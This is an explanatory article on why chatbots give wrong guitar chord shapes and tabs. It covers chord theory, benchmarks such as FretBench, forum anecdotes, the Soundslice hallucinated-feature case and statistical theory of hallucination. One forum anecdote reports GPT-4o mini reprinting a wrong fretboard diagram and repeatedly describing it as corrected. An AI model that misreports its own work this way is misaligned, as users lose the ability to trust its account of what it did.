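# Why chatbots that write fluent prose make mistakes in chord shapes and other exact details

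## What is a chord shape, and how does a chatbot come to write one?

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini nearly always write grammatical prose, and it is usually to the point. They are less dependable on exact details such as dates, book titles and guitar fret numbers. A chatbot may explain clearly what a C major chord is, then give finger positions that produce a different chord, with no change of tone to warn the reader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the abilities of such systems "jagged" because they do very well on difficult tests but still fail at some basic tasks.

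Guitar chords are a convenient way to study this unevenness. A chord shape is short, anyone with a list of notes can check it, and its correctness doesn't depend on how well the surrounding sentences read. Many models of late 2026 handle chord theory well, so an old complaint may no longer hold. Understanding why the mistakes happen takes a little music theory and machine learning.

### Notes, frets and chords

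Western music divides the octave into twelve notes. Seven have plain letter names, A to G. The other five are named after a neighbouring note, with a sharp (♯) if they are one step above it or a flat (♭) if they are one step below. Going up from C, the notes are C, C♯, D, D♯, E, F, F♯, G, G♯, A, A♯, B, and then C again, an octave higher. Each step is called a half step, or semitone. *Half Steps, Whole Steps, and Accidentals*, an open textbook chapter by Hamm, describes it as the smallest distance between two notes in Western notation. The piano has no black key between E and F or between B and C, so those pairs are only a semitone apart. The same pitch can have two names, such as C♯ and D♭.

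Most guitars have six strings. In standard tuning they sound E, A, D, G, B and E, from lowest to highest. Metal strips called frets cross the neck, and pressing a string against one shortens the part that vibrates, which raises the note. Each fret adds one semitone, as Berklee Online's *A Beginner’s Guide to Reading Guitar Music* explains. On the A string, for example, the first fret gives A♯, the second B and the third C. Anyone who knows this rule and the order of the twelve notes can work out the note at any point on the neck.

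A chord is a set of notes that sound together. LibreTexts' *Triads*, another open textbook chapter, sets the minimum at three different notes. A major chord consists of a starting note called the root, the note four semitones above it and the note seven semitones above it, so C major is C, E, G. A minor chord has the same outer notes but a middle note one semitone lower, so C minor is C, E♭, G. On a guitar, that difference is one fret on one string.

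Repeating a note in another octave does not change the chord's name. Guitarists rely on this when they play a three-note chord on up to six strings. If the lowest note isn't the root, LibreTexts adds it after a slash, so a C major chord with E at the bottom is written C/E.

### Spelling, shape, fingering and tablature

Musicians have several ways of putting a chord in writing, and chatbots do differently on each of them.

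A chord spelling is a list of note names, such as C, E, G for C major, and applies to a piano or a choir as much as to a guitar. A chord shape gives the fret to press on each guitar string, from the lowest string to the highest, with 0 for an open string (played without pressing it) and x for a silent one. The shape that most beginners learn for C major is x32010, which takes six small steps to check.

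| String | Open note | Fret | Counting up | Note that sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th (lowest) | E | x | | none |
| 5th | A | 3 | A♯, B, C | C |
| 4th | D | 2 | D♯, E | E |
| 3rd | G | 0 | | G |
| 2nd | B | 1 | C | C |
| 1st (highest) | E | 0 | | E |

The strings in x32010 sound C, E, G, C and E. Without the repeats, the notes are C, E and G, with C at the bottom, so the chord is C major. Changing one character gives x32000, in which the second string sounds B instead of C. The notes are then C, E, G and B, which form a different chord, C major seventh. Because x32000 is a valid chord and looks like an ordinary shape, a reader who does not count the frets cannot tell that it is wrong for C major.

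Fingering is distinct from shape and means which finger presses which string or, on a trumpet, which valves the player presses. For x32010, the guitar maker Fender teaches the ring finger on the A string, the middle finger on the D string and the index finger on the B string. Chord charts number the fingers from 1 for the index to 4 for the little finger, according to another Fender lesson, so this chord's fingering is 3, 2, 1, which happens to match its frets. Higher up the neck, C major has the shape 8-10-10-9-8-8 and the fingering 1-3-4-2-1-1, with the index finger lying flat across the strings at the eighth fret.

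Human teachers make mistakes in these details too. Fender's instructions for the eighth-fret chord leave out the ninth fret on the G string, even though the player is supposed to strum all six strings. Anyone who follows them exactly, with the index finger flat, plays E♭ instead of E, which makes the chord C minor.

Tablature, or tab, has one line per string and numbers for the frets, and people often type it in plain characters:

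```
e|---0---
B|---1---
G|---0---
D|---2---
A|---3---
E|---x---
```

This is x32010 again, but with the highest string on top, so the numbers run in reverse order down the page. Tab can record a whole song, but it usually leaves out the rhythm. *DECIBEL* (2020), a research project that uses such files to help software recognise chords in recordings, points out that tablature shows where the fingers go, not which pitches sound. Enthusiasts have put millions of tabs on the web, where anyone can post one, and many contain errors or gaps.

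A C major chord is always spelled C, E, G, but it can be played with several shapes. Besides x32010 and the eighth-fret version, Fender teaches x3555x, which sounds C, G, C, E. *Guitar Chord Diagram Suggestion for Western Popular Music* (D'Hooge, Bigo and colleagues, 2024) counted the shapes that transcribers had attached to each chord name in two collections of guitar files. The median chord name had 11.5 different shapes in the smaller collection, which professionals made, and 24 in the larger one, which a community of users built. G major had 33 shapes in the smaller collection and 108 in the larger. These counts overstate the real choice, because most of the variety comes from transcribers who disagree about whether a string is silent, and some of the labels in the larger collection are wrong. Even so, a chatbot's shape can differ from the one in a songbook and still be correct, so the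 only sure way to check it is to work out the notes.

### From a question to a row of frets

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that its developers have trained to predict text. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or symbols. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The chatbot writes both a paragraph about harmony and a row of fret numbers this way. It has no separate chord calculator to work out the fret numbers unless the developer has connected one.

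The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a large network of simple processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training algorithm automatically adjusts these connections whenever the model makes a mistake, so that its performance improves.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which presumably includes many guitar lessons and typed tabs. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns to predict faulty tabs in the same way as correct ones. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that answers questions instead of just continuing a document.

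Many recent models also produce thinking, which is text that works through a problem before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that systems that write out such intermediate steps perform better, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. For a chord, the thinking might be the same string-by-string count as in the table above.

A model stores what it has learned across a huge quantity of numbers called weights, which do not include a chord dictionary it could consult. A chatbot can answer from the weights alone, or it can search the web, fetch a chord chart or run a short program that counts semitones. The result then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, list retrieval and tool use among the effective ways to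 reduce false answers, but these methods do not guarantee a correct one. Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that outside sources may conflict with one another, which seems more likely than not with amateur tabs.

### Three kinds of error behind one wrong chord

A chatbot's false answers are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI defines as plausible but false statements by a language model. In OpenAI's example, a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. For questions with a single right answer, the company sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, such as "I don't know". A guitar student given a wrong chord shape may practise it for a week, when an abstention would have sent them to look the chord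 up elsewhere.

Alansari and Luqman use the word hallucination more broadly, for fluent output that is factually wrong or lacks outside support, and they divide it into many types. Three of these types cover most of the errors a chatbot can make in a chord.

The simplest kind of mistake is a false fact. Their example is a model that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A chatbot would make the same kind of mistake with chords if it gave x32000 as the standard shape for C major, much as a person might misremember a telephone number.

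A failed calculation is different because the model can start from correct information. The survey's example is a model that calculates 5+5×5 as 50 instead of 30. A chatbot might similarly spell C major correctly as C, E, G, but then place the C on the open B string instead of at its first fret, which again gives x32000.

The remaining type is a misreading of the user's own text. In the survey's example, the user supplies a passage about how plastic harms marine life, and the model answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. A guitarist might give a chatbot a pasted tab, a list of chords or a note about an unusual tuning, and the chatbot can misread any of these. Suppose a player writes that the strings are tuned to D, A, D, G, A, D and asks for C major. The reply x32010 would be right in standard tuning, but in this tuning it produces the notes C, E, G, B♭ and D, which form a C ninth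 chord.

These musical cases are invented, but they show why a wrong chord shape is poor evidence of its cause. A misremembered C major and a miscounted one can look identical. Different causes also need different remedies. Adding lessons about standard tuning to the training text would not help a player whose tuning the chatbot overlooked, and a chord dictionary would not help if the chatbot looked up the wrong entry.

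In all three cases, the sentences around the frets can be faultless. The same model produces both the explanation and the shape, one token at a time. Why can it write a good paragraph about a chord and then print the wrong frets?

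## What do chatbots get wrong about chords and tabs, and how well do they do now?

The best models of 2026 spell difficult chords correctly and read typed tabs with few mistakes. We know much less about how well they produce a chord shape from memory, which is what a guitarist is most likely to want. The only published test of that skill seems to date from 2023, and the best model in it got fewer than half of the shapes right. Musicians have also posted many anecdotes about wrong tabs, diagrams and fingering charts, but the ones with a date are from 2025, and nobody recorded how often the same chatbots got such things right.

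A model can score well on naming notes in a tab and spelling chords but still print the wrong frets for a chord shape. It can name a note in a tab without remembering any chords, because the question contains the frets, and it can spell C major without knowing anything about the guitar. To produce a chord shape, it needs both the notes of the chord and the layout of the strings.

### Chord shapes from memory

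Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models the names of 120 guitar chords, without charts or tabs, and asked for the frets in standard tuning. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave correct frets for 47.5% of the chords. The older GPT-3.5 got 30.8% right, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 got 5%. The second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2 got one of the 120 chords right.

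An answer counted as correct if the frets sounded every note of the chord and no other notes, so a model could choose any of a chord's many shapes. This rule is sometimes too strict. Many guitarists play C7 (C, E, G and B♭) as x32310, which would have counted as wrong because it leaves out the G, though few teachers would object to it. The rule is also too lenient, because Wu and colleagues did not check whether a human hand could reach the frets.

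GPT-4's results varied a lot between kinds of chord. The test had twelve chords of each kind.

| Kind of chord | Notes when the root is C | Correct shapes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Power chord (two notes) | C, G | 10 |
| Minor seventh | C, E♭, G, B♭ | 10 |
| Major | C, E, G | 8 |
| Minor | C, E♭, G | 7 |
| Suspended second | C, D, G | 7 |
| Suspended fourth | C, F, G | 6 |
| Dominant seventh | C, E, G, B♭ | 3 |
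| Sixth | C, E, G, A | 3 |
| Diminished seventh | C, E♭, G♭, B♭♭ (sounds like A) | 3 |
| Augmented seventh | C, E, G♯, B♭ | 0 |

Each row covers only twelve chords, so small differences between rows don't mean much. Still, GPT-4 got 9 of the 24 plain major and minor chords wrong, and beginners learn major and minor chords first.

When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which notes the six guitar strings sound when open and at the first two frets, it made no mistakes in standard tuning. It also made none in drop D, in which the player lowers the bottom string from E to D. Yet its score for chord shapes fell to 22.5% in drop D, even though a shape that leaves the bottom string silent, such as x32010, works in both tunings. With two other strings retuned instead, GPT-4 got 1.7% of the shapes right.

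The researchers also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, which usually helped models of that period. It lowered GPT-4's score from 47.5% to 42.5% on guitar chords in standard tuning, and from 39.8% to 20.4% in a similar test with 108 ukulele chords. But it raised the score in all five altered guitar tunings, to at most 26%. These results are roughly what one would expect from a model that has memorized many common shapes and is poor at working out new ones.

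GPT-4's figures are more than three years old, and the 47.5% figure is not a fair description of a current chatbot. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models, and there seem to be no published scores on chords or tabs at all for the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. These models probably produce much better shapes than GPT-4 did, but that is an inference from how much models have improved at spelling chords.

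### Reading a tab

In FretBench's *I asked 14 AI models to read guitar tabs* (2026), a developer recalls asking Gemini for guitar help and getting confident answers that were wrong about the basics. The developer wrote a 182-question test to find out whether other models had the same trouble, and put it online in March 2026.

Each question consists of a short tab, its tuning and a request for one note, such as the third note on the high E string. The instructions also give the order of the twelve notes and explain how to read tab. The model has to find the right number in a grid of typed characters and count up from the open string. For example, if the frets on the high E string are 0, 3, 5, 7, 5 and 3, the third note is at the fifth fret, which is A. Guessing at random among the twelve notes would be right about 8% of the time. Since the question supplies all the facts, a wrong answer comes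 from misreading the tab or miscounting rather than from forgetting a chord.

The first scores, from March 9, were badly wrong because the marking program dropped every sharp sign, so it read a correct F♯ as F and marked it as an error. Two entries in the answer key were also wrong. The developer fixed the program and the key, then marked the stored answers again. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale rose from 0% to a tie for first place, and MiniMax M2.5 rose from 5.5% to 82.97%. The scores below come from FretBench's *Corrected results*, which cover 18 models.

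| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 94.51% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 94.51% |
| Kimi K2.5, with thinking | 94.51% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.53% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.74% |

In the same month, the best models read tabs nearly perfectly, while a widely used one got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong.

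Some doubts remain about the corrected scores. Dropped sharps cannot fully explain the DeepSeek model's initial 0%, because Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 83.5% with the same faulty marking. The program must therefore have been able to read correct answers to most questions. The developer also mentions ten questions that all 18 models failed, and suspects the marking rather than the models. Each of the four leaders missed exactly ten questions, so the test may still have some faults. If so, the leaders may be better than 94.51% suggests.

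Unusual tunings made the task harder. The average score across all the models was 68.4% in standard tuning, 63.2% in drop D, 55.4% with every string a semitone lower, and 50.2% in drop D♭, which lowers every string by a semitone and the bottom string by two more. The counting rule is the same in all four tunings, but the open strings differ. In drop D♭, the fifth fret on the highest string gives A♭ instead of A because the open string is E♭ instead of E. The four leading models still scored 96.88% in drop D, the mildest change, compared with 97% to 98.5% in standard tuning.

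Thinking made little difference on FretBench. Switching it on cost DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale two questions and MiniMax M2.5 five, while Kimi K2.5 gained three.

The top eight entries all belonged to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer suspects that these models split the dashes, bars and digits of a tab into more convenient tokens than GPT-5.4 or Claude do, but this hasn't been tested. The models also differ in training text, size and other ways, so the ranking alone can't show whether tokenization is the reason.

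### Spelling chords and answering theory questions

Chatbots handled words much better than chords in a 2025 study of exam questions. In *Teaching LLMs Music Theory with In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Pond and Fujinaga tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the theory exam that students of Canada's Royal Conservatory of Music took in August 2024. They left out one composition question because it is hard to mark objectively. The models received the printed music as text, in four file formats, and answered each question three times per format.

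All three models scored 100% on terminology and music history in every format. On the chord question, they scored 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and format. The exception was GPT-4o with the MusicXML format, which scored 45%. The best overall result was 52%, below the pass mark of 60% and the students' average of 88%.

These numbers exaggerate the gap in musical knowledge because they also reflect how well the model writes files. A question about terms needs only a few words, but several others required a valid music file. Many wrong answers were corrupted or unreadable files, and Pond and Fujinaga point out that the model may have understood the music well enough in those cases.

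The researchers then added subject guides and worked examples to the prompts, which ran to as many as 7,000 words. Claude's overall score rose to 75% in its best format, enough for honours. Pond and Fujinaga describe the improvement on chords as limited, which is fair for GPT-4o and Gemini, since neither scored above 40%. But Claude's chord score rose from 0% to 70% in two of the formats, so it could evidently do much of the work once the prompt explained how.

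Newer models can spell chords without such help. A set of twelve deliberately awkward chord-spelling questions, posted online by July 2026, was meant to be a lasting benchmark. Its creator expected free models to score between 30% and 50%, but GPT 5.6 Sol spelled all twelve chords correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91% and GPT 5.5 scored 83%. Of the older models, GPT 4.1 scored 16% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0%.

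The hardest question called for an awkward chord, a seventh chord with a raised fifth built on B♯, the second note of the A♯ minor scale. Its notes are B♯, D♯♯, F♯♯♯ and A♯. On a piano these are the same keys as C, E, G♯ and B♭, but the chord must be spelled with the letters B, D, F and A, so the F needs three sharps. Many musicians have never seen a triple sharp. A third of all the models, old and new, answered correctly. The chord is an augmented seventh, the kind for which GPT-4 had found no correct shape in twelve attempts.

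The test was small, with twelve questions in a single message. The comparison between years isn't quite even, because Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 answered without thinking and the prompt told every model to reply with only the answers. Some newer models also did worse, as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro for no obvious reason. Still, a rise from 0% to 91% is hard to explain by luck. The test covers only note names, not strings or frets, so it doesn't show whether GPT 5.6 Sol could turn its correct spellings into playable shapes.

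The most recent test results on music come from *PianoBench* (November 2026), a broader test of musical perception and reasoning that can give models the notes as either sound or text. Models scored up to 93% when they received the notes as text and thought step by step. GPT 5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B both did substantially better with thinking than without it. Several open models did poorly when they had to pick out the notes from a recording. Like FretBench, the text version supplies the notes, so it measures what a model can work out from them rather than which notes it can remember.

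### Tabs of famous songs

A song's opening riff is a specific sequence of notes that a chatbot can't work out from the rules of harmony. It has to recall the notes from its training or look them up.

Wu and colleagues tested a simple version of this in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to name individual notes from the first seven notes of eight famous tunes in C major, including *Twinkle Twinkle Little Star* and *Happy Birthday*. It named 48.2% of the notes correctly, or 64.3% when it worked step by step. Without the steps, it named the first note correctly for seven of the eight tunes, but the third note for only one.

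For rock songs, the evidence is only anecdotal. Mike Geronsin, a guitar teacher who runs the YouTube channel The-Art-of-Guitar, had an AI write tabs of songs by Metallica, Guns N' Roses and Nirvana, then played them against the originals. According to MusicRadar's *It’s not even the same song!*, much of the text around the music was correct, including the band names, but the notes were very different from the originals. Geronsin thought the AI's opening for Metallica's "Blackened" sounded more like a riff by Slayer, another metal band, and that some of the invented riffs would have been good in a song of their own. The model had produced something in the right style, but it wouldn't be much help to someone learning "Blackened".

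MusicRadar does not name the chatbot. heise online's *Songsterr uses AI to create fairly accurate guitar tabs* describes a video by Geronsin in which ChatGPT and Grok invent notes for Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit" that sound similar to the song but are far off. Neither article gives the model versions, so readers can't tell whether newer versions would make the same mistakes.

Published tab books contain errors as well. The official book for the Metallica album placed the "Blackened" riff around the second fret of the D string, while the band plays it around the seventh fret of the A string. Both positions produce the same note, E, so readers learned an awkward hand position but still heard the right pitch, whereas the chatbot's tab got the tune wrong.

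Songsterr, a tab service with its own specialised AI, did far better with songs by the same bands. heise online tried it on riffs from three of them and found the results close to the tabs in professional guitar magazines, with an occasional wrong note or wrong position on the neck. But Songsterr works from a recording, whereas the chatbots apparently had to write the songs from memory. The comparison is therefore useful to someone who needs a tab today, but it doesn't show how well a chatbot would transcribe the same recording.

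### Diagrams, exercises and fingering charts

In May 2025, a user of a music software forum asked GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, for a diagram of every E, G♯ and B on the guitar neck, the three notes of the E major chord. The thread, *Sad tale of trying to get ChatGPT4o mini to produce a simple fretboard diagram*, reproduces the conversation at length. The model's first diagram had a single G♯ on it. After the user objected, the model produced an apology and a promise of a more accurate version, then printed the same diagram again.

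The user then typed the correct line for the G string and asked the model to copy it. The model kept moving every note up by one fret, which puts G♯ where A belongs, and kept describing the result as corrected. Later the user asked whether it understood the order of the notes. It recited all twelve correctly but then failed to apply that order to the diagram, putting a G in the wrong place.

This is one long conversation with one weak model. Another forum member gave the task to GPT-4.1, a larger model of the same period, and posted a diagram that a third member judged correct. The original poster had not known the models differed so much.

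The same thread contains a wrong chord shape that is easy to miss. A member pasted in a long, well-organised reply from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and suggested that it would have saved the poster a day's work. The reply correctly gives x32010 for C major, but then gives x02220 as an example of A minor. Those frets sound A, E, A, C♯ and E, which make A major. The correct shape for A minor, x02210, appears a few lines later, and the surrounding text doesn't mark either shape as doubtful.

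A similar report comes from the forum of the guitar teaching site JustinGuitar, in a discussion that began with Keith's *An example of why you should never trust AI answers*. Another member had used Microsoft's Copilot to study the blues. Copilot answered a theory question correctly and cited lessons from the site. Its practice plan had a sensible structure, but most of the plan's short tabs were wrong, with mislabelled strings and frets and notes from outside the scale. Copilot's "think deeper" setting seemed to the member to give better answers.

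Chatbots make similar mistakes with other instruments. A trumpet player who used ChatGPT to prepare teaching material gave up on it in 2025, complaining that it could not even get a fingering chart right. This is surprising, because a trumpet's three valves allow only eight combinations and any beginner's book has the chart. The player did not name the model or show the faulty chart, and we cannot tell from one complaint how common the error was. It would be easy to repeat the request with a current model.

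### The tab importer that did not exist

ChatGPT also gave false information about what people could do with a tab. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In 2025 its developer, Adrian Holovaty, noticed that the site's error logs contained screenshots of ChatGPT conversations with typed guitar tabs. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, recalls being puzzled for weeks before trying ChatGPT and finding that it was telling people to open a Soundslice account and import the tab to hear it.

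Soundslice could not import typed tabs and, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* notes, had never advertised that it could. This error was a false claim about a product rather than about strings or frets, and it was believable because a site that plays sheet music might well play tabs too. Enough people received the same advice and acted on it to produce a steady stream of failed uploads.

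The company considered posting a notice telling visitors to ignore ChatGPT's advice. In the end it wrote a tab importer, which had been near the bottom of its to-do list. Holovaty was glad to offer something useful but had mixed feelings about building a feature in response to misinformation.

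## Why does training teach good prose more reliably than exact facts?

The patterns of English appear in every sentence of a language model's training text, but a particular fact may appear only once, or never. This difference explains much of why a model can write fluently and still get details wrong, but not all of it. A common chord shape such as x32010 must appear in the training text many times, yet GPT-4 got 9 of the 24 plain major and minor chords wrong in 2023. The order in which models learn things also matters, and a chord shape leaves far less room for error than a sentence does.

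### Grammar and birthdays

In *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues explained statistically why language models make false statements. Their explanation rests on the difference between recurring patterns, such as grammar and spelling, and details that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Someone who has read enough English can tell that "Greatings" is misspelled even in a new sentence, but after memorizing a million people's birthdays, they would still have only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the next person's.

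In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe this contrast using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension from learning theory. The VC dimension of a family of possible rules is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label yes or no in every combination. The larger it is, the more examples a learner needs to eliminate the wrong rules. Grammar has a fairly short description, so its dimension is comparatively small. The dimension for birthdays grows with the number of people, because one person's birthday doesn't restrict another's.

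Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements, although real text contains many, including faulty tabs. This assumption lets them show that a model would produce falsehoods even if it had learned only from true sentences.

### An "is it valid?" quiz

The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid.

Among all plausible statements of some kind, such as every pairing of a name with a birthday, some are valid and the rest are errors. One could make a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, appearing in the same proportions as in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The question for each item is whether it is valid.

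A language model can take this quiz without further training, because it assigns a probability to any text. If the probability of a statement is above a cut-off, the model's answer counts as yes, and otherwise as no. The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then relates the model's mistakes in the quiz to the errors in its own writing:

```
err  ≥  2 × err_iiv  −  |V| / |E|  −  δ
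```

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of quiz items that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of errors, and the vertical bars mean the number of statements in a set. δ (delta) measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. It is the difference between how often the model writes any of the statements it rates above the cut-off and how often the training text contains one of them.

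To illustrate the theorem, suppose a model has never seen the birthdays of 1,000 particular people. Ignoring leap years, there are 365,000 possible statements pairing one of them with a birthday. The model has no reason to favor any date, so it gives each statement the same probability, 1/365,000. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the model rejects every item in the quiz, including all the valid statements.

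| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | Share of quiz items misjudged | 50% |
| V | Valid statements | 1,000 |
| E | Errors | 364,000 |
| δ | Mismatch above the cut-off | 0, as no statement is above it |
| err | Share of the model's own statements that are false | At least 99.73%, by the theorem |

The model's real error rate is 364 out of 365, or 99.73%, which is almost exactly the figure the theorem gives. Yet every sentence the model writes about these people could be perfect English.

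The factor of 2 arises because errors fill only half of the quiz, so each error has a 1/(2|E|) chance of being the next item. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error more than twice as often as it appears in the quiz.

The argument needs one more step for valid statements that the model wrongly rejects. When δ is small, the model writes statements below the cut-off about as often as they appear in the training text. Each valid statement below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can supply only a small part of this output, at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest must be errors.

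For spelling, the same theorem gives a minimum error rate of zero, because a model that has learned to spell gives correct words a high probability and misspellings a very low one, and so makes almost no mistakes in the quiz.

A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes a false statement, although it would do terribly in the quiz. Horokh and Rizzo find that δ is close to 1 in this case, which cancels the rest of the formula. So the theorem makes errors inevitable for models that match their training text closely and still cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, but not for every model.

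Pretraining pushes models towards such a match. If a model writes its favoured statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues prove that δ measures how quickly the predictions begin to improve with this scaling, so training tends to shrink δ. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, comparable to a weather forecaster's forecasts implying about as many rainy days overall as there actually were.

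A model can also make mistakes where there is a clear pattern, if its design is unsuited to learning that pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. Kalai and colleagues similarly attribute language models' trouble with counting letters to tokens, which usually obscure the letters inside them. If the FretBench developer is right that some models split tabs into awkward tokens, those models' misread frets would be errors of this kind too.

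### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many don't appear at all. If a birdwatcher lists 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Alan Turing came up with this method, called the Good–Turing estimate. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are the only ones about that person, roughly a fifth of later questions will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model could in principle memorize every birthday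 after a single mention and still not know these.

The full version, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

```
err  ≥  sr  −  2 / min|E_c|  −  (35 + 6 ln N) / √N  −  δ
```

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and "min" refers to the question with the fewest. For birthdays that number is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on N. With a billion examples, it subtracts another half a point, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% if δ is zero. With a million examples, it subtracts almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The round figure of 20% therefore assumes a very large training set, which is realistic for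 a chatbot.

The proof depends on the training text containing no information about the missing answers. Kalai and colleagues note in their supplement that we can imagine drawing the unseen birthdays at random after training ends. No training method could then help the model predict them.

They also prove that the rule is close to the best possible. A simple procedure could memorize every answer it has seen, abstain as often as the training text does, and otherwise pick among the possible dates with equal probability. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its error rate would barely exceed the singleton rate. Real models can do much worse because they may not remember everything they have seen.

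The theorem rests on several strong assumptions besides error-free text. Each question has one right answer, picked at random from a fixed list and independently of the answers to other questions. Each answer can be written only one way, people ask each question as often as it comes up in training, and an abstention counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when the text contains mistakes, when a fact has several wordings or when the questions differ from the training text, which seems a safe guess. But the theorem does not cover facts that are partly predictable, such as a founding year that is easier to guess because the institution's name indicates the century.

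The rule applies only to pretrained models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. This makes the model poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so the minimum no longer applies to it. In practice this only partly works, and one reason is that the usual scoring methods reward guessing.

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier form of the rule, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025) were the first to test it experimentally, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before, on 10,000 film facts, each made up of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose almost in a straight line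 from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements rose only half as fast as the share of facts that appeared once because δ also grew.

These models are very different from a chatbot, but Miao and Kearns found that false statements also increased with the share of facts that appeared only once when they gave language models further training on short biographies. Repeating a small part of the training examples, as little as 5%, made the models overconfident about familiar facts and cut false statements by up to 40% without making the models less accurate. This conflicts with developers' usual efforts to remove repeated text.

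It is unclear how much of this applies to chords. Country capitals appear so often in the training text that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article titles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, in reference lists and on the authors' own sites, yet models are notorious for inventing titles. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

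Like titles, common chord shapes appear all over the web. They also aren't arbitrary, because the tuning and the notes in the chord determine which frets are right. The seen-once rule is therefore a poor explanation for a wrong C major, but a better one for an invented riff from a little-known song, whose tab may appear in the training text once or not at all.

### General statistics come before individual facts

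Experiments with made-up biographies show that a model can become fluent long before it learns any particular fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a unique name and six details: birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. They turned these details into short biographies with varied sentences, then trained a small language model on them. For each person, they reserved some sentence forms for the test, so the model could not succeed just by repeating a training sentence.

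The model learned in three phases. Very early, it picked up which cities, universities and employers occur and how often. At this point it predicted the details as well as any model could without knowing anything about individuals. It would complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of" with a plausible city, but it was no more likely to choose Shanghai, the correct one, for Zhu than for anyone else.

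The model's performance then stopped improving for a long time. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the population. The model began to connect names with their details only after the plateau ended. The pattern held when the researchers changed the model's size, the number of people and the training settings.

Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model was gradually learning to look back at the person's name when predicting a detail. It does this through attention, the part of the network that controls how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. When the researchers restarted training from scratch but substituted the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Until a model uses the right part of the text, it learns little about the person from an error in predicting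 their city.

A model may learn chord shapes in similar phases. It could learn early that a shape is a row of six characters that often starts with x and contains small numbers, and learn much later which row belongs to which chord. In between, it would produce convincing but wrong shapes. This is a guess by analogy, since the experiment used only biographies and every detail in them had to be memorized.

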